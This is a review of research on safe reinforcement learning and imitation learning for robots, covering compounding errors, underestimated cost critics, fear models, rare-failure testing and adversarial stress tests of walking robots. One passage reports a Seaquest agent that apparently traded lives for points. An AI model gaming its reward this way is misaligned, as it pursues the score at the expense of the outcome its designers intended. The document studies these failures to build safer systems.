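Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) connect the bound to coverage in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learned policy visits a state and how often the expert does. The extra cost is then at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε, with ε again measured in the expert's states. Coverage improves the guarantee only if C × u is less than T. In a task of 500 steps where a mistake adds at most 5 to the total cost (u = 5), C has to be below 100. If the policy is near the edge one step in 1,000 and the expert was there one step in 100,000, C is already at least 100. If the policy reaches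 a state that the expert never visits, C is infinite and only the quadratic bound applies.

A policy that can match the expert perfectly has no errors to compound. Spencer and colleagues suspected that common benchmarks allow such a match, so they trained policies by plain imitation on 25 expert runs per task. On Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure has to stay upright, imitation scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496. On HalfCheetah it scored 4,605 against 4,487. It fell further behind on Ant, with 3,353 against 4,186, but scores there varied widely. They conclude that these benchmarks are too easy to reveal the compounding errors that engineers see on real systems.

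Human demonstrators also make mistakes and correct them, so their data often contains some recoveries. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) trains on 20,000 remote-controlled demonstrations in a simulator, and its method for dividing each one into stages has to allow for operators' retries. Dropping a cup does little harm, but few operators would let a robot nearly fall downstairs to show how it should recover.

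### When mistakes compound more

The quadratic bound can also be too low. It counts how often the learned policy's actions differ from the expert's, but when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the policy almost never matches the expert exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in stable systems, where disturbances die out, if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic.

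The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's behaviour keeps its own system stable but destabilises the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which system is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would copy neither expert. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy tested. The researchers designed the system to be difficult, so the result is weak evidence of how often real robots behave this way.

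The same paper proves that plain imitation avoids the problem if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out and the expert stabilises the system. This is a strong theoretical argument for broad coverage. However, the demonstrations have to be spread around the expert's usual path, and the result is not specific to states near hazards.

Experiments suggest that errors do compound, but that this is easily confused with other problems. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), the simplest baseline, a policy that copies one action at a time, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts across 51 manipulation tasks, and the best of five modified versions reached 9.8%. The paper attributes such failures to compounding errors and focuses on policies that predict a sequence of actions, which do better.

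Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested why such policies benefit from carrying out several actions before looking again. One explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Another is that human experts act partly from memory, which a policy that sees only the last moment or two can't copy. When the simulated expert used only the current state, the policies generally did best by looking again after every action. On a furniture assembly task, this change to the expert had a much larger effect than measures to reduce compounding. The researchers trained each policy on at least 200 demonstrations, and they suspect that compounding matters more with less data.

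### Choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates

In reinforcement learning with a cost limit, thin data can also make danger look smaller than it is. A cost critic learns to estimate how much constraint violation will follow from an action. In some methods, when the policy exceeds its limit, each update moves the critic's estimate toward the cost just incurred plus the lowest estimate among the next actions. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains that this lowest estimate tends to be too low, even if each estimate is right on average.

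Suppose two actions have the same true cost, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. The lower estimate equals the average of the two minus half the gap between them. The expected average is the true cost, and the expected gap is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s, so the lower estimate is on average about 0.56s too low. With ten equally costly actions, the lowest estimate is on average about 1.54s too low.

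In the robot example, where 20% of near-hazard states lead to a fall, suppose the critic has 1,000 samples for each of two equally risky actions. The lower of its two risk estimates is then about 0.7 percentage points too low on average. With 10 samples each, it is about 7 points too low, so a risk of 20% looks like 13%.

This bias concentrates near hazards partly because data is scarce there and partly because outcomes vary more. Far from a hazard, nearly every attempt ends safely, so estimates vary little even with ten samples. Near one, some attempts fail and others don't, so the estimates would be noisier even with the same amount of data.

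The bias is smaller if one action is clearly safer. If the two actions truly differ by 2s, the expected minimum is 0.05s too low. The bias also shrinks if the errors are correlated, which is likely when one network estimates similar actions. But each biased estimate feeds into the estimates for earlier states, so the error can spread backwards from the hazard and accumulate.

Many algorithms train a separate policy network instead of taking an explicit minimum. For these, Gao and colleagues compare the policy update based on the critic's cost estimates with the one based on true costs. The first update gives a lower estimated cost but a higher true cost than the second. Unless the critic overestimates the cost of the second update on average, it must therefore underestimate the cost of the first. A critic that overestimates costs enough would avoid this bias. Gao and colleagues also measured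 underestimation in two existing algorithms.

A policy within its cost limit faces a related problem when it maximizes reward. Suppose the limit is 0.10, and ten rewarding actions each have a true cost of 0.12. If the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, each action has a 16% chance of looking permissible, and the chance that at least one does is 82%. A policy that picks the most rewarding action among those that look safe will therefore often pick one whose cost the critic has underestimated.

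### Actions absent from the data

More samples of the same kind reduce noise, but they don't correct errors in cases the data leaves out. Suppose a car's critic predicts stopping distance from speed and has data only at 5 and 10 m/s. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², the true distances are 2.5 m and 10 m. A straight line through these points predicts 25 m at 20 m/s, but the true distance is 40 m. More stops at 5 and 10 m/s would not reduce this error.

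A neural network is more flexible than a straight line, but it still has to extrapolate beyond its data. Its estimate of an action's penalty can be too high or too low, and a policy that looks for actions with low estimated penalties tends to find the underestimates. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy eventually tries such an action and the critic corrects its estimate, perhaps after a crash. In offline reinforcement learning, the error can persist because the data is fixed.

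Caution during data collection can make this worse. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study safety filters for a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag without spilling its contents. Standard methods train the filter's critic on the actions of a cautious safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. In use, the critic has to rate the actions of a different policy that does grasp it, and those are the actions it has the least data on.

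Nakamura and colleagues trained the critic on a mixture of actions from both policies and made its measure of distance from failure smoother. On the real robot, the safe completion rate was 80%, up from 38% with an earlier type of filter. Because they changed several things at once, the better coverage may account for only part of the gain.

### The critical set

A policy can be safe without information about every possible failure. Massiani and colleagues formalize this for a controller that has a preferred action in each state and takes the closest action to it that its current estimate allows. For states where failure is still avoidable, they define the *critical set* as the fatal actions that are at least as close to the preferred action as the best safe one.

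Suppose a hovering craft can choose any thrust from 0 to 0.8, and any thrust below 0.5 leads to a crash. If its policy prefers 0.3, the closest safe thrust is 0.5. Fatal thrusts from 0.1 up to 0.5 are at least as close to 0.3, so they form the critical set. Thrusts below 0.1 are also fatal, but the craft would choose 0.5 before any of them, so labeling them safe by mistake would not cause a crash.

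Massiani and colleagues prove that if the estimate allows the best safe actions, the controller chooses exactly those actions if and only if the estimate excludes the whole critical set. Because the best safe actions are available, the controller never takes an action further from its preference than they are, so it takes either one of them or an action in the critical set. Excluding the whole critical set therefore leaves only the best safe actions. If any part of the set remains, the controller could choose a fatal action that is at least as close to its preference as the best safe ones.

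This weakens the case that rare failure data must lead to unsafe policies. If a policy already prefers a safe action in every state, its critical set is empty and it needs no failure data. How much a policy has to learn about failures depends on which fatal actions it would otherwise choose. This is why the simulated hovercraft could do well with an estimate that missed 43% of the safe combinations of state and action. When Massiani and colleagues replaced its policy with one that chose actions at random, every fatal action became critical. The estimate then had to include almost all the safe combinations, and after 197 samples it missed only 9% of them.

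The result requires a system without randomness, a reliable signal of which states are failures, and a controller that can learn by trying actions. The controller then keeps choosing critical actions until its estimate excludes them, which causes some crashes. A policy that learns from fixed recordings can't test actions this way, and the recordings may leave out the very actions it would mistakenly choose.

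Massiani and colleagues also assume that the preferred actions stay fixed, and they acknowledge that the critical set changes when the policy does. Training for reward constantly changes the policy. A robot that has learned where to step at walking pace may come to prefer running, and the fatal actions it favors at that speed may be ones it has never tried.

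## Simulated experiments with reward-maximising agents

In a simulator, researchers can let an agent fail thousands of times and count the failures directly. One of the earlier experiments of this kind tested whether an agent that has learned to avoid a hazard keeps avoiding it.

### Forgetting a known hazard

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues built a small game called Adventure Seeker in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first released in 2016). A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position s between 0 and 1. Each turn, the player moves left or right by 0.01, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, and earns a reward of s. A player who goes past either end falls, which ends the attempt.

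The game has a simple solution: go right when below a certain height and left when above it. Always going right is a bad strategy. A player who does so from the middle of the hill falls after about 50 turns with about 37 points. A player who hovers around 0.9 earns that much in 42 turns and can keep playing.

Lipton and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on this game. A deep Q-network works like Q-learning, but uses a neural network instead of a table of estimates. The agent soon learned to stay on the hill. With more training, however, its policy changed to always going right, and it began to fall again.

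Lipton and colleagues blame the way the network gets its data. It trains on a replay buffer, a store of recent steps. If the buffer holds 10,000 steps and the agent stays on the hill for longer than that, no falls remain in it. Nothing in the data then contradicts the general pattern that higher is better, and the network's estimates can drift until going right looks best everywhere. Keeping all past steps only delays the problem, because falls become an ever smaller share of the data. They also argue that a bigger penalty for falling doesn't help, because the penalty is recorded only in the falls and disappears from the buffer when they do.

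This is good evidence that avoiding a hazard can make a policy worse at handling it. Lack of room is a poor explanation for the falls, since a simple rule prevents nearly all of them. The loss of data not only stalled improvement but also undid what the agent had learned.

Their remedy is a *fear model*, a second network that estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within k steps. Whenever the agent fails, the last k states go into a permanent store of danger states, and the earlier ones go into a store of safe states. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both, however rare failures have become. The Q-network then moves each estimate toward

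reward + highest estimate in the next state − λ × (fear of the next state),

where λ sets the strength of the fear. In Adventure Seeker, k was 5 and λ was 40. Five steps cover about 0.05 of the hill, so the fear applies mainly near the ends, and staying out of the top 5% costs at most 0.05 points per turn. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

The fear model changes the reward as well as the data, penalising the agent before it reaches the edge and again for the fall. Lipton and colleagues also tried changing only the data, by training the ordinary network on catastrophic states more often, but this did no better than the standard method. They give no details of the test, but it suggests that restoring the missing data isn't always enough, at least if the extra samples show the failure and not the states that lead up to it.

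Their results on Cart-Pole, a task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, suggest that the useful examples are those earlier, near-hazard states, where the agent can still act. The ordinary network eventually failed at a constant rate. With a small k, some agents with a fear model survived for millions of steps, but others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often put the danger at between 10% and 50%, which gave the agent a graded warning. Lipton and colleagues therefore raised k to 20.

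Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fear model raised the score and reduced the number of lives lost. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored in the time allowed, while the one with a fear model learned quickly. This doesn't show that the fear model prevents forgetting, because the ordinary agent had learned nothing to forget. In Seaquest, the score rose but the agent lost lives about as often as before. They suspect that it had found a way to trade lives for points.

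They prove that fear reduces reward only slightly under one condition. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states. With a perfect fear model, the penalty lowers that policy's reward by at most λε per step. The policy that is best with the penalty scores at least as well when the penalty is counted, and removing the penalty can only raise its reward. It therefore earns at most λε less per step than the original best policy. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, this is 0.005, which is negligible. With λ = 40, it is 0.4, a weak guarantee when the maximum reward is 1. The condition is also doubtful wherever reward keeps rising up to the edge of danger, because the best policy may then spend much of its time in danger states.

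### Rare failures that random tests miss

Adventure Seeker's failures are easy to see because the agent falls repeatedly. Better agents fail so rarely that an ordinary test may not reveal any failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five agents to drive a car around randomly generated tracks without touching a wall, and five to keep a humanoid figure standing from a random starting pose.

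The typical humanoid trained for just under 300,000 attempts and afterwards fell about once in 110,000. Testing it on another 300,000 random poses would leave a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

To find failures faster, the researchers trained a network to predict from the starting conditions whether the agent would fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used attempts recorded during its training, when it was weaker. They also gave the network the stage of training as an input, so that it could tell whether a failure was due to a difficult start or an unskilled agent. They then drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

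| Agent | Attempts to find a failure, random starts | Attempts, starts chosen by the predictor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

These are medians over the five agents. The search reduced the computing time needed to find a case of a humanoid falling from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate how often an agent fails overall. Testing mostly difficult starts would exaggerate the failure rate, so failures from oversampled starts have to count for less. If the test picks a start 100 times too often, a failure from it counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is most precise when each start is oversampled in proportion to the square root of its failure probability, so a start that is four times as risky should be oversampled twice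 as much. For the humanoid, getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence took 15,000 attempts, compared with 510,000 using random starts. For the car, it took 750 attempts, compared with 11,000.

Random testing is also bad at telling good agents from mediocre ones. In a comparison of 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training, 36 had not failed once by the end of the random tests. Using the predictor's estimates to choose an agent gave one at least three times as reliable as the one that would be chosen by random testing.

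These results show that failures cluster in certain poses. The chosen poses led to a fall about once in 33 attempts, thousands of times the average rate. The paper doesn't report how close these poses were to falling or how many similar ones the agent had trained on, so either thin training data or a small margin for error could explain the clustering.

In another test, they restarted the humanoids from poses that had led to falls during training. They found a new fall after a median of 10,000 attempts, about eleven times faster than with random poses. Some poses therefore stayed risky even though training had included them, which suggests that they are intrinsically hard. But one of the five humanoids now handled every pose it had once failed from, and still fell from others. That agent had apparently learned its specific training cases without learning to handle similar ones, as one would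 expect from poor coverage. With one agent on one task, the evidence for either explanation is weak.

### Cost estimates that are too low

A policy can also look safe during training because its cost critic underestimates costs. Gao and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by comparing the critic's estimates at various points in training with the actual discounted costs, averaged over 1,000 attempts with the current policy.

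They did this for two standard algorithms. CPO restricts each update to a small change in the policy that should keep the cost within its limit, while PID Lagrangian adjusts a penalty during training. Both algorithms' critics consistently underestimated costs across the environments tested. Gao and colleagues plot the gap but give no figures for it, and they don't separate states near hazards from the rest. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that critics underestimate costs, but doesn't test the more specific prediction that they do so most near hazards.

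Their remedy, called MICE, adds an extra cost to states that resemble known unsafe ones. The agent stores the unsafe states from its previous round of practice. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar stored states. One at distance l contributes

0.001 / (l² + 0.001),

and the extra cost is the square root of the sum. Ten exact matches give an extra cost of about 3.2. Ten states at a distance of 0.1 give 0.95, and ten at a distance of 1 give only 0.1. The algorithm then rescales these values and multiplies them by a weight, which rises when the critic underestimates the true cost and falls when it overestimates it. The weight also shrinks over the course of training, so that the extra cost eventually disappears.

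Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. They used six random seeds, ten million steps per run and a cost limit of 25. Compared with four existing methods, MICE broke the cost limit less and earned similar or better rewards. On the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its cost estimates were also much closer to the true values.

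Part of this improvement may come from plain caution. The paper's bound on the worst possible violation falls by exactly the total extra cost, as if the developer had set a lower limit. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced the memory with a constant extra cost of 3, 5 or 15 everywhere. Rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Extra caution therefore seems to work better when the algorithm directs it at known unsafe states.

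They also trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate, a common way to counter this bias. This reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it. Two networks that learn from the same experience tend to make similar errors, so the higher estimate can still be too low.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the memory also protects against the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues describe. This seems doubtful, because the memory holds only the previous round's unsafe states. If the agent avoids a hazard for a whole round, the hazard drops out of the memory, whereas Lipton and colleagues' store of danger states keeps it. MICE also doesn't collect extra data near hazards. Its results show that correcting the cost estimates there reduces violations, but not whether more data would have corrected them too.

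### Small errors in what the agent observes

Even a policy that rarely breaks its limit in training may have little room for error. Liu and colleagues tested their argument that the best policy is fragile because it sits at its cost limit. They used PPO-Lagrangian to train simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" on two tasks. In Run, an agent earns reward for speed but must stay below a speed limit and between two boundaries. In Circle, it earns reward for following a large circle that lies partly outside the permitted area.

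The researchers then corrupted the agents' observations. Their main attack changes each input by at most 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for the other agents. At every step, it searches for the false observation that will make the policy choose the action with the highest estimated reward. The attack is not designed to cause violations, but they occurred on every task.

| Task | Reward, normal → attacked | Cost, normal → attacked | Cost under attack after training with random errors | Cost under attack after training against this attack |
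|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 625 | 0.2 → 184 | 184 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 359 | 0 → 79 | 33 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 → 714 | 1.3 → 121 | 81 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 296 | 1.3 → 89 | 95 | 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 122 | 4.6 → 20 | 23 | 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 232 | 4.5 → 81 | 55 | 3.0 |

Each figure is an average over five trained agents and 50 attempts per agent. On four of the six tasks, the attack raised both reward and cost, so the agents had been giving up reward to stay within the limit. This supports the idea that maximising reward moves a policy toward its limits. For the car on the Run task, the attack raised reward by only 11% but resulted in a cost of 184.

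On Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the attack lowered the reward it was meant to raise. A likely reason is that it chooses each false observation as if the agent will receive correct observations from then on, but the attack continues. A false observation that seems likely to raise reward when used for one step can therefore lead to low reward over a whole attempt.

An attack that tried to raise the cost directly did clearly less damage than the reward attack on three tasks, about the same on two, and slightly more on Drone-Circle. Liu and colleagues attribute the reward attack's strength to policies that earn high reward while breaking the cost limit. Thin data may also contribute, because the direct attack relies on a cost critic, which has few violations to learn from when the policy seldom breaks its limit.

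Another comparison shows that *where* an error occurs matters. One existing attack tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible at every step. It lowered reward but was bad at causing violations, and on Car-Circle it caused fewer than random errors did. When Liu and colleagues limited it to states with a high estimated cost, it caused more violations despite interfering less often. They explain that constant interference makes the agent perform so badly that it seldom gets near the limit. The restricted attack acts only when the agent is already there, where a small error does more harm. This is evidence for lack of room, since errors near the limit can be more dangerous without being larger.

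The last two columns of the table come close to an experiment that changes only the training data. Both sets of agents used the same algorithm on the same tasks and trained with corrupted observations. Random corruption gave little protection on most tasks, whereas training against the reward attack reduced the cost under that attack to below 7 on every task. The amount of disturbance in the training data therefore matters less than whether the disturbance takes the agent into the situations that cause violations.

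However, when there was no attack, the agents trained to resist it earned between 11% and 49% less reward than the original agents. They may have learned to handle states near the limit better, or they may simply have kept further away from them. Starting both kinds of agent from the same near-hazard states would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

### Adding examples of failure

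In *ConBaT*, Meng, Vemprala and colleagues (2023) varied the number of failures in the training data more directly. They started with a policy that drives a simulated racing car by imitating recorded driving. They kept this policy fixed and trained a safety critic on safe runs and on runs that ended in a crash. If the critic predicts that the policy's next action will lead to an unsafe state, the program searches for the smallest change to the action that avoids that state.

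The critic learns to treat only the last state of each crash as unsafe. It learns that states well before the crash are safe, and the states in between have no label. Removing crashes therefore removes very little of the data overall but most of the critic's information about danger.

The researchers trained critics on different shares of the available crashes and let each drive 128 times for up to 1,000 steps:

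| Share of the crashes used | Drives that ended in a collision, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 128 |
| 5% | 7 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 100% | 1 |

The step from 0% to 5%, where collisions fall from 128 to 7, adds the critic as well as the crashes, because the results in the first row are identical to those of the original policy with no critic. Only the other rows isolate the effect of the failure data, and they show a much smaller effect. Using twenty times as many crashes reduced collisions from 7 to 1, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the two critics were equally good.

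A second simulation, in which a car with a laser scanner drives around a mapped office, gave similar results. The full dataset contained 2,131 crashes. Using 21 of them made the share of safe drives 9% higher than with imitation alone. With 106, the car did better than with any other method tested, including several that learn by trial and error and usually crash far more often in training.

These results support a limited version of the thin-data explanation. A few examples of failure seem to help a lot, and additional examples help much less. This fits Massiani and colleagues' argument that a controller only has to recognise the fatal actions it would otherwise choose. A policy that already drives fairly well may choose few such actions.

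The examples also have to represent the situations the car will meet. Meng and colleagues trained a racing car on one track and tested it on two others. It never crashed at Silverstone but crashed in 62% of drives at Austin. A car trained by imitation without a critic crashed in every drive on both tracks. Austin may contain situations the training track lacks, or it may leave less room for error, so the result doesn't show why the first car crashed more often there.

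### Removing costly trajectories

The experiment in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* removed data instead of adding it, retraining the policy on only the lowest-cost fifth of the trajectories. The policy still met the cost limit, which seems at first to contradict the claim that thin data near a limit makes policies less safe.

The method, called FOCAL, learns two critics from the recordings. One estimates reward, and the other, the hazard critic, estimates whether an action will lead to a violation. In each state, the policy proposes 16 actions similar to the recorded ones. The program discards those that the hazard critic rates as unsafe and takes the most rewarding of the rest. If the critic rates them all as unsafe, the program takes the one rated least dangerous. Near the estimated limit, the policy also keeps its proposals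 closer to typical recorded behaviour.

The test covered three running tasks with a speed limit. Rewards were scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest totals in the recordings, and the cost limit was 10.

| Task | Average cost of the trajectories kept | Reward, full data | Reward, lowest-cost fifth | Cost of either policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10.5 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Hopper | 18.9 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0 |
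| HalfCheetah | 10.8 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0 |

Even the trajectories that remained had an average cost above the limit. Fewer than 3% of the original recordings had no violations, so the researchers couldn't build a large enough dataset from those alone. If each step above the speed limit costs 1, the 449 trajectories kept for the ant contain about 4,700 violations. Judging by the results in *ConBaT*, that could be more than enough to learn where the speed limit is.

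The cut may not have thinned the data near the limit. For the ant and HalfCheetah, it kept trajectories whose cost was close to 10 on average and removed those that went far beyond it, so behaviour close to the limit may have become a larger share of the data. The paper describes the test as one of reduced coverage, which is probably right in absolute numbers, but it doesn't measure how many states near the speed limit remained.

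The choice of tasks also made the test easy, because with the full data the policy used none of its allowance on any of the three. On two tasks the experiment didn't include, a drone that has to fly fast within limits and an ant that has to run in a circle, the original policy used 58% and 76% of its allowance. The hazard critic had rated the action safe in 26% and 22% of the steps before a violation on those tasks. Some of those actions may have been harmless, because the calculation counts every step before a violation as unsafe, even if the agent made its mistake much later. Still, losing data near the limit seems most likely to cause violations on these two tasks.

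A separate test in the paper helps explain the loss of reward. FOCAL was trained on a quarter of the trajectories, presumably chosen at random, for four tasks. HalfCheetah is the only task in both tests, and its reward fell from 0.95 to 0.90 with this quarter, slightly more than with the lowest-cost fifth. On the other three tasks, the reward with a quarter of the data ranged from about the same to 24% lower. With the lowest-cost fifth, the ant lost 43% of its reward and the hopper lost 67%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but these large losses probably come from removing the fast, high-cost trajectories and not only from having less data.

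In the same test, costs sometimes rose as the data shrank. On a task in which a drone flies in circles, FOCAL used none of its cost allowance with the full data and 53% with a quarter of the trajectories. FISOR, an older method, went from 3% to 67% on a running task for the ant. Both stayed within the limit, but these increases show that less data can make a policy less safe as well as less rewarding.

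The result for the lowest-cost fifth is therefore evidence against a simple version of the claim, that any loss of data near a limit leads to more violations. But FOCAL stays close to recorded behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about a policy that pushes toward its limit without having learned what happens there.

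## Stress tests of walking robots

The agents in the previous experiments existed only in simulation. With a walking robot, researchers can provoke a fall in simulation and then check whether the same disturbance topples the real robot.

### Practice that stops at the fall

Most walking policies are trained on thousands of simulated robots at once, as in *PointWalker*. Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2026) used 8,192 copies of a humanoid in *Watch Your Step*. Each policy update drew on 24 steps from every copy, about 65 minutes of walking in total, and learning levelled off after roughly 15,000 updates, or nearly two years of walking.

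No simulator matches the real world exactly, so developers randomly vary the simulation, a technique called *domain randomisation*. They change properties of the robot and the ground, push the robot, and add noise to its sensor readings. Heyrman and colleagues also inserted occasional large errors into the robot's estimate of its own speed. A policy that copes with all these variations is more likely to work on the real robot.

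In their simulator, an attempt ends when the body tilts by more than 0.7 radians, about 40 degrees, and the robot restarts. This avoids wasting computing time on robots that have already fallen, but the training data contains nothing from beyond that tilt and little from just before it. If an attempt lasts 1,000 steps, one attempt in 50 ends in a stumble, and the stumble lasts 25 steps before the cut-off, then stumbles make up one step in 2,000. That is still about 1.5 million steps over all of training, but each update would use only about 100 of them, from about four stumbles.

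Some simulators stop even earlier, when the robot strays too far from the motion it is copying. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026), a paper on humanoid acrobatics, points out that robots often survive such deviations, so these common stopping rules cut out recoveries as well as falls. To estimate the risk of a real fall, the study recorded separate simulated runs and counted a failure only when a part other than a foot touched the ground.

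A policy may fail in the part of a stumble that its training left out. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) simulated a wheeled robot whose support gives way. Policies trained only on firm ground rarely prevented a fall, while one trained on the collapse usually did. The policies also differed in how they triggered the retreat, so the missing training may explain only part of the difference in falls.

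*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes an extreme case. Its simulators were neural networks that learned how a four-legged robot moves from 10,000 recorded steps, none of which included a fall. Policies trained in these simulators seemed safe there, falling at most once in 512 attempts. In an ordinary physics simulator, the same policies fell in all 80 attempts. The lack of falls in the training data is probably not the only reason, because the policies' states and commands were also far from the recorded ones in general.

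### An adversary that learns to topple a robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for falls that standard tests miss. They trained an *adversary*, a second neural network that disturbs a robot while its walking policy acts to keep it upright. They tested mostly on ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

The adversary also learns by reinforcement learning. When the aim is a fall, its reward at each step is

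−1 + 0.1g + 0.05s + 5q

until the robot fails. Here g runs from −1 for a robot standing upright to +1 for one lying down, s measures how fast the body is rocking, and q measures how far the joints exceed their torque limits. A steady, upright robot costs the adversary 1.1 points per step, and a fall ends the losses. The last two terms reward it for making the robot wobble or strain, so it can learn something before it has ever caused a fall. When Shi and colleagues removed the terms for posture and rocking, or the term for torque, the adversary still succeeded but took about three times as long to train.

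A simpler design rewards the adversary for lowering the walking policy's reward. With this design, the adversary never made the robot fall. The walking policy loses points for moving at the wrong speed or using too much torque, but after a fall it only stops receiving reward, so the adversary did better by making the robot walk badly for a long time.

Shi and colleagues also kept the disturbances realistic, since a large enough force will topple any robot, by limiting the size of each disturbance and how quickly it could change. In their main experiment, a disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so it needed at least a fifth of a second to grow from zero to full strength. They did not disturb the joint sensor readings, because modern joint sensors have negligible errors.

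Without further restriction, the adversary tended to flip between opposite extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do. The researchers therefore penalized large weights in the adversary's network. The product of the layers' weight norms limits how sharply the output can change with the input, so smaller weights make the attacks vary more smoothly.

### A thousand pushes and a hundred volunteers

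The first target was a simple policy that walks on flat ground at 0.4 m/s without seeing the terrain. The adversary could push the body along each of two axes with up to 100 newtons, about a fifth of the weight of a 50 kg robot.

Shi and colleagues compared it with four standard tests:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
- a new random push every two seconds
- a push of maximum strength in a new random direction every two seconds
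- a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the adversary caused one every time. A developer who had run only the standard tests could have concluded, with 95% confidence, that such pushes topple the robot in fewer than 0.3% of trials. That would be correct for random pushes, but the developer would not know that an adversary could reliably topple the robot with pushes of the same strength.

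People were not much better than random pushes at finding the weakness. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. The volunteers could push it with the same force and also alter its commands for sideways movement and turning. Each had five minutes after learning the controls, but only three succeeded. Their successful attacks took an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds to topple the robot. An adversary that could change its output only five times a second, and received no data about the joints, took 1.38 seconds.

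The comparison favours the adversary, which had a whole training run to learn from. It still shows that a team of engineers could spend an afternoon pushing a robot and miss a serious weakness, even in a policy trained without random pushes.

### A robot proven underground

Shi and colleagues then attacked a much stronger policy, which had controlled ANYmal robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots explored tunnels and caves. The policy uses terrain data, and robots running it rarely fall in the real world.

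For the test on the real robot, the adversary could change the speed commands by up to 0.5 m/s and the turning command by up to 0.5 rad/s. It could also falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees. These changes toppled the robot on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality, although the researchers stopped the real robot just before it hit the floor. When they reduced the orientation error to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both settings.

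An error of 3 degrees can occur in normal operation. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's estimate with a motion-capture system while it walked on flat indoor ground, and the error peaked at almost 3 degrees. It tends to be larger on slippery or uneven ground. The limit of 2 degrees is less reassuring than it may seem, because they shrank an existing attack instead of training a new one for the smaller range, and a better attack might need a smaller error.

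False orientation readings, hostile commands, and forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet never made the robot fall on their own, but any two of them together did. Real falls seem to be similar. Meng and colleagues, who developed the *SafeFall* predictor, identified six main causes of falls in tests with a real humanoid and found that they rarely occur alone. For example, a foot may slip while the controller is responding late. A test that varies one disturbance at a time can therefore miss the combinations that usually make robots fall.

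On simulated stairs, the adversary steered and turned the robot toward the edge of a step before trying to topple it. On flat ground, it attacked without this manoeuvre. This fits the idea that a policy is weakest near a hazard, but it doesn't show why, since any robot has less room to recover at the edge of a step.

### Why random disturbances miss the weakness

Domain randomisation is meant to prevent such failures, so Shi and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained one policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, and another without them. The first withstood stronger attacks than the second, but an adversary limited to 100 newtons still toppled it.

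The reason is probably that a fatal attack depends on a sequence of disturbances. An attack that lasts 1.38 seconds and changes five times a second consists of about seven pushes. If each push had to come from one particular direction out of four, a random sequence of seven would be fatal once in 4⁷, or 16,384, tries. A thousand random sequences would have a 94% chance of missing it, and such sequences would make up a tiny share of the robot's training. The training data can therefore include many examples of each individual push but very few of the fatal combinations.

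### Repairing the policy

Shi and colleagues next trained the competition policy further in simulation with the same reward, but with a 5% chance that a robot would meet the adversary instead of random disturbances. They then trained new adversaries against the retrained policy. Even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, these adversaries failed to topple the robot in simulation or in the real world, where an operator also pushed it.

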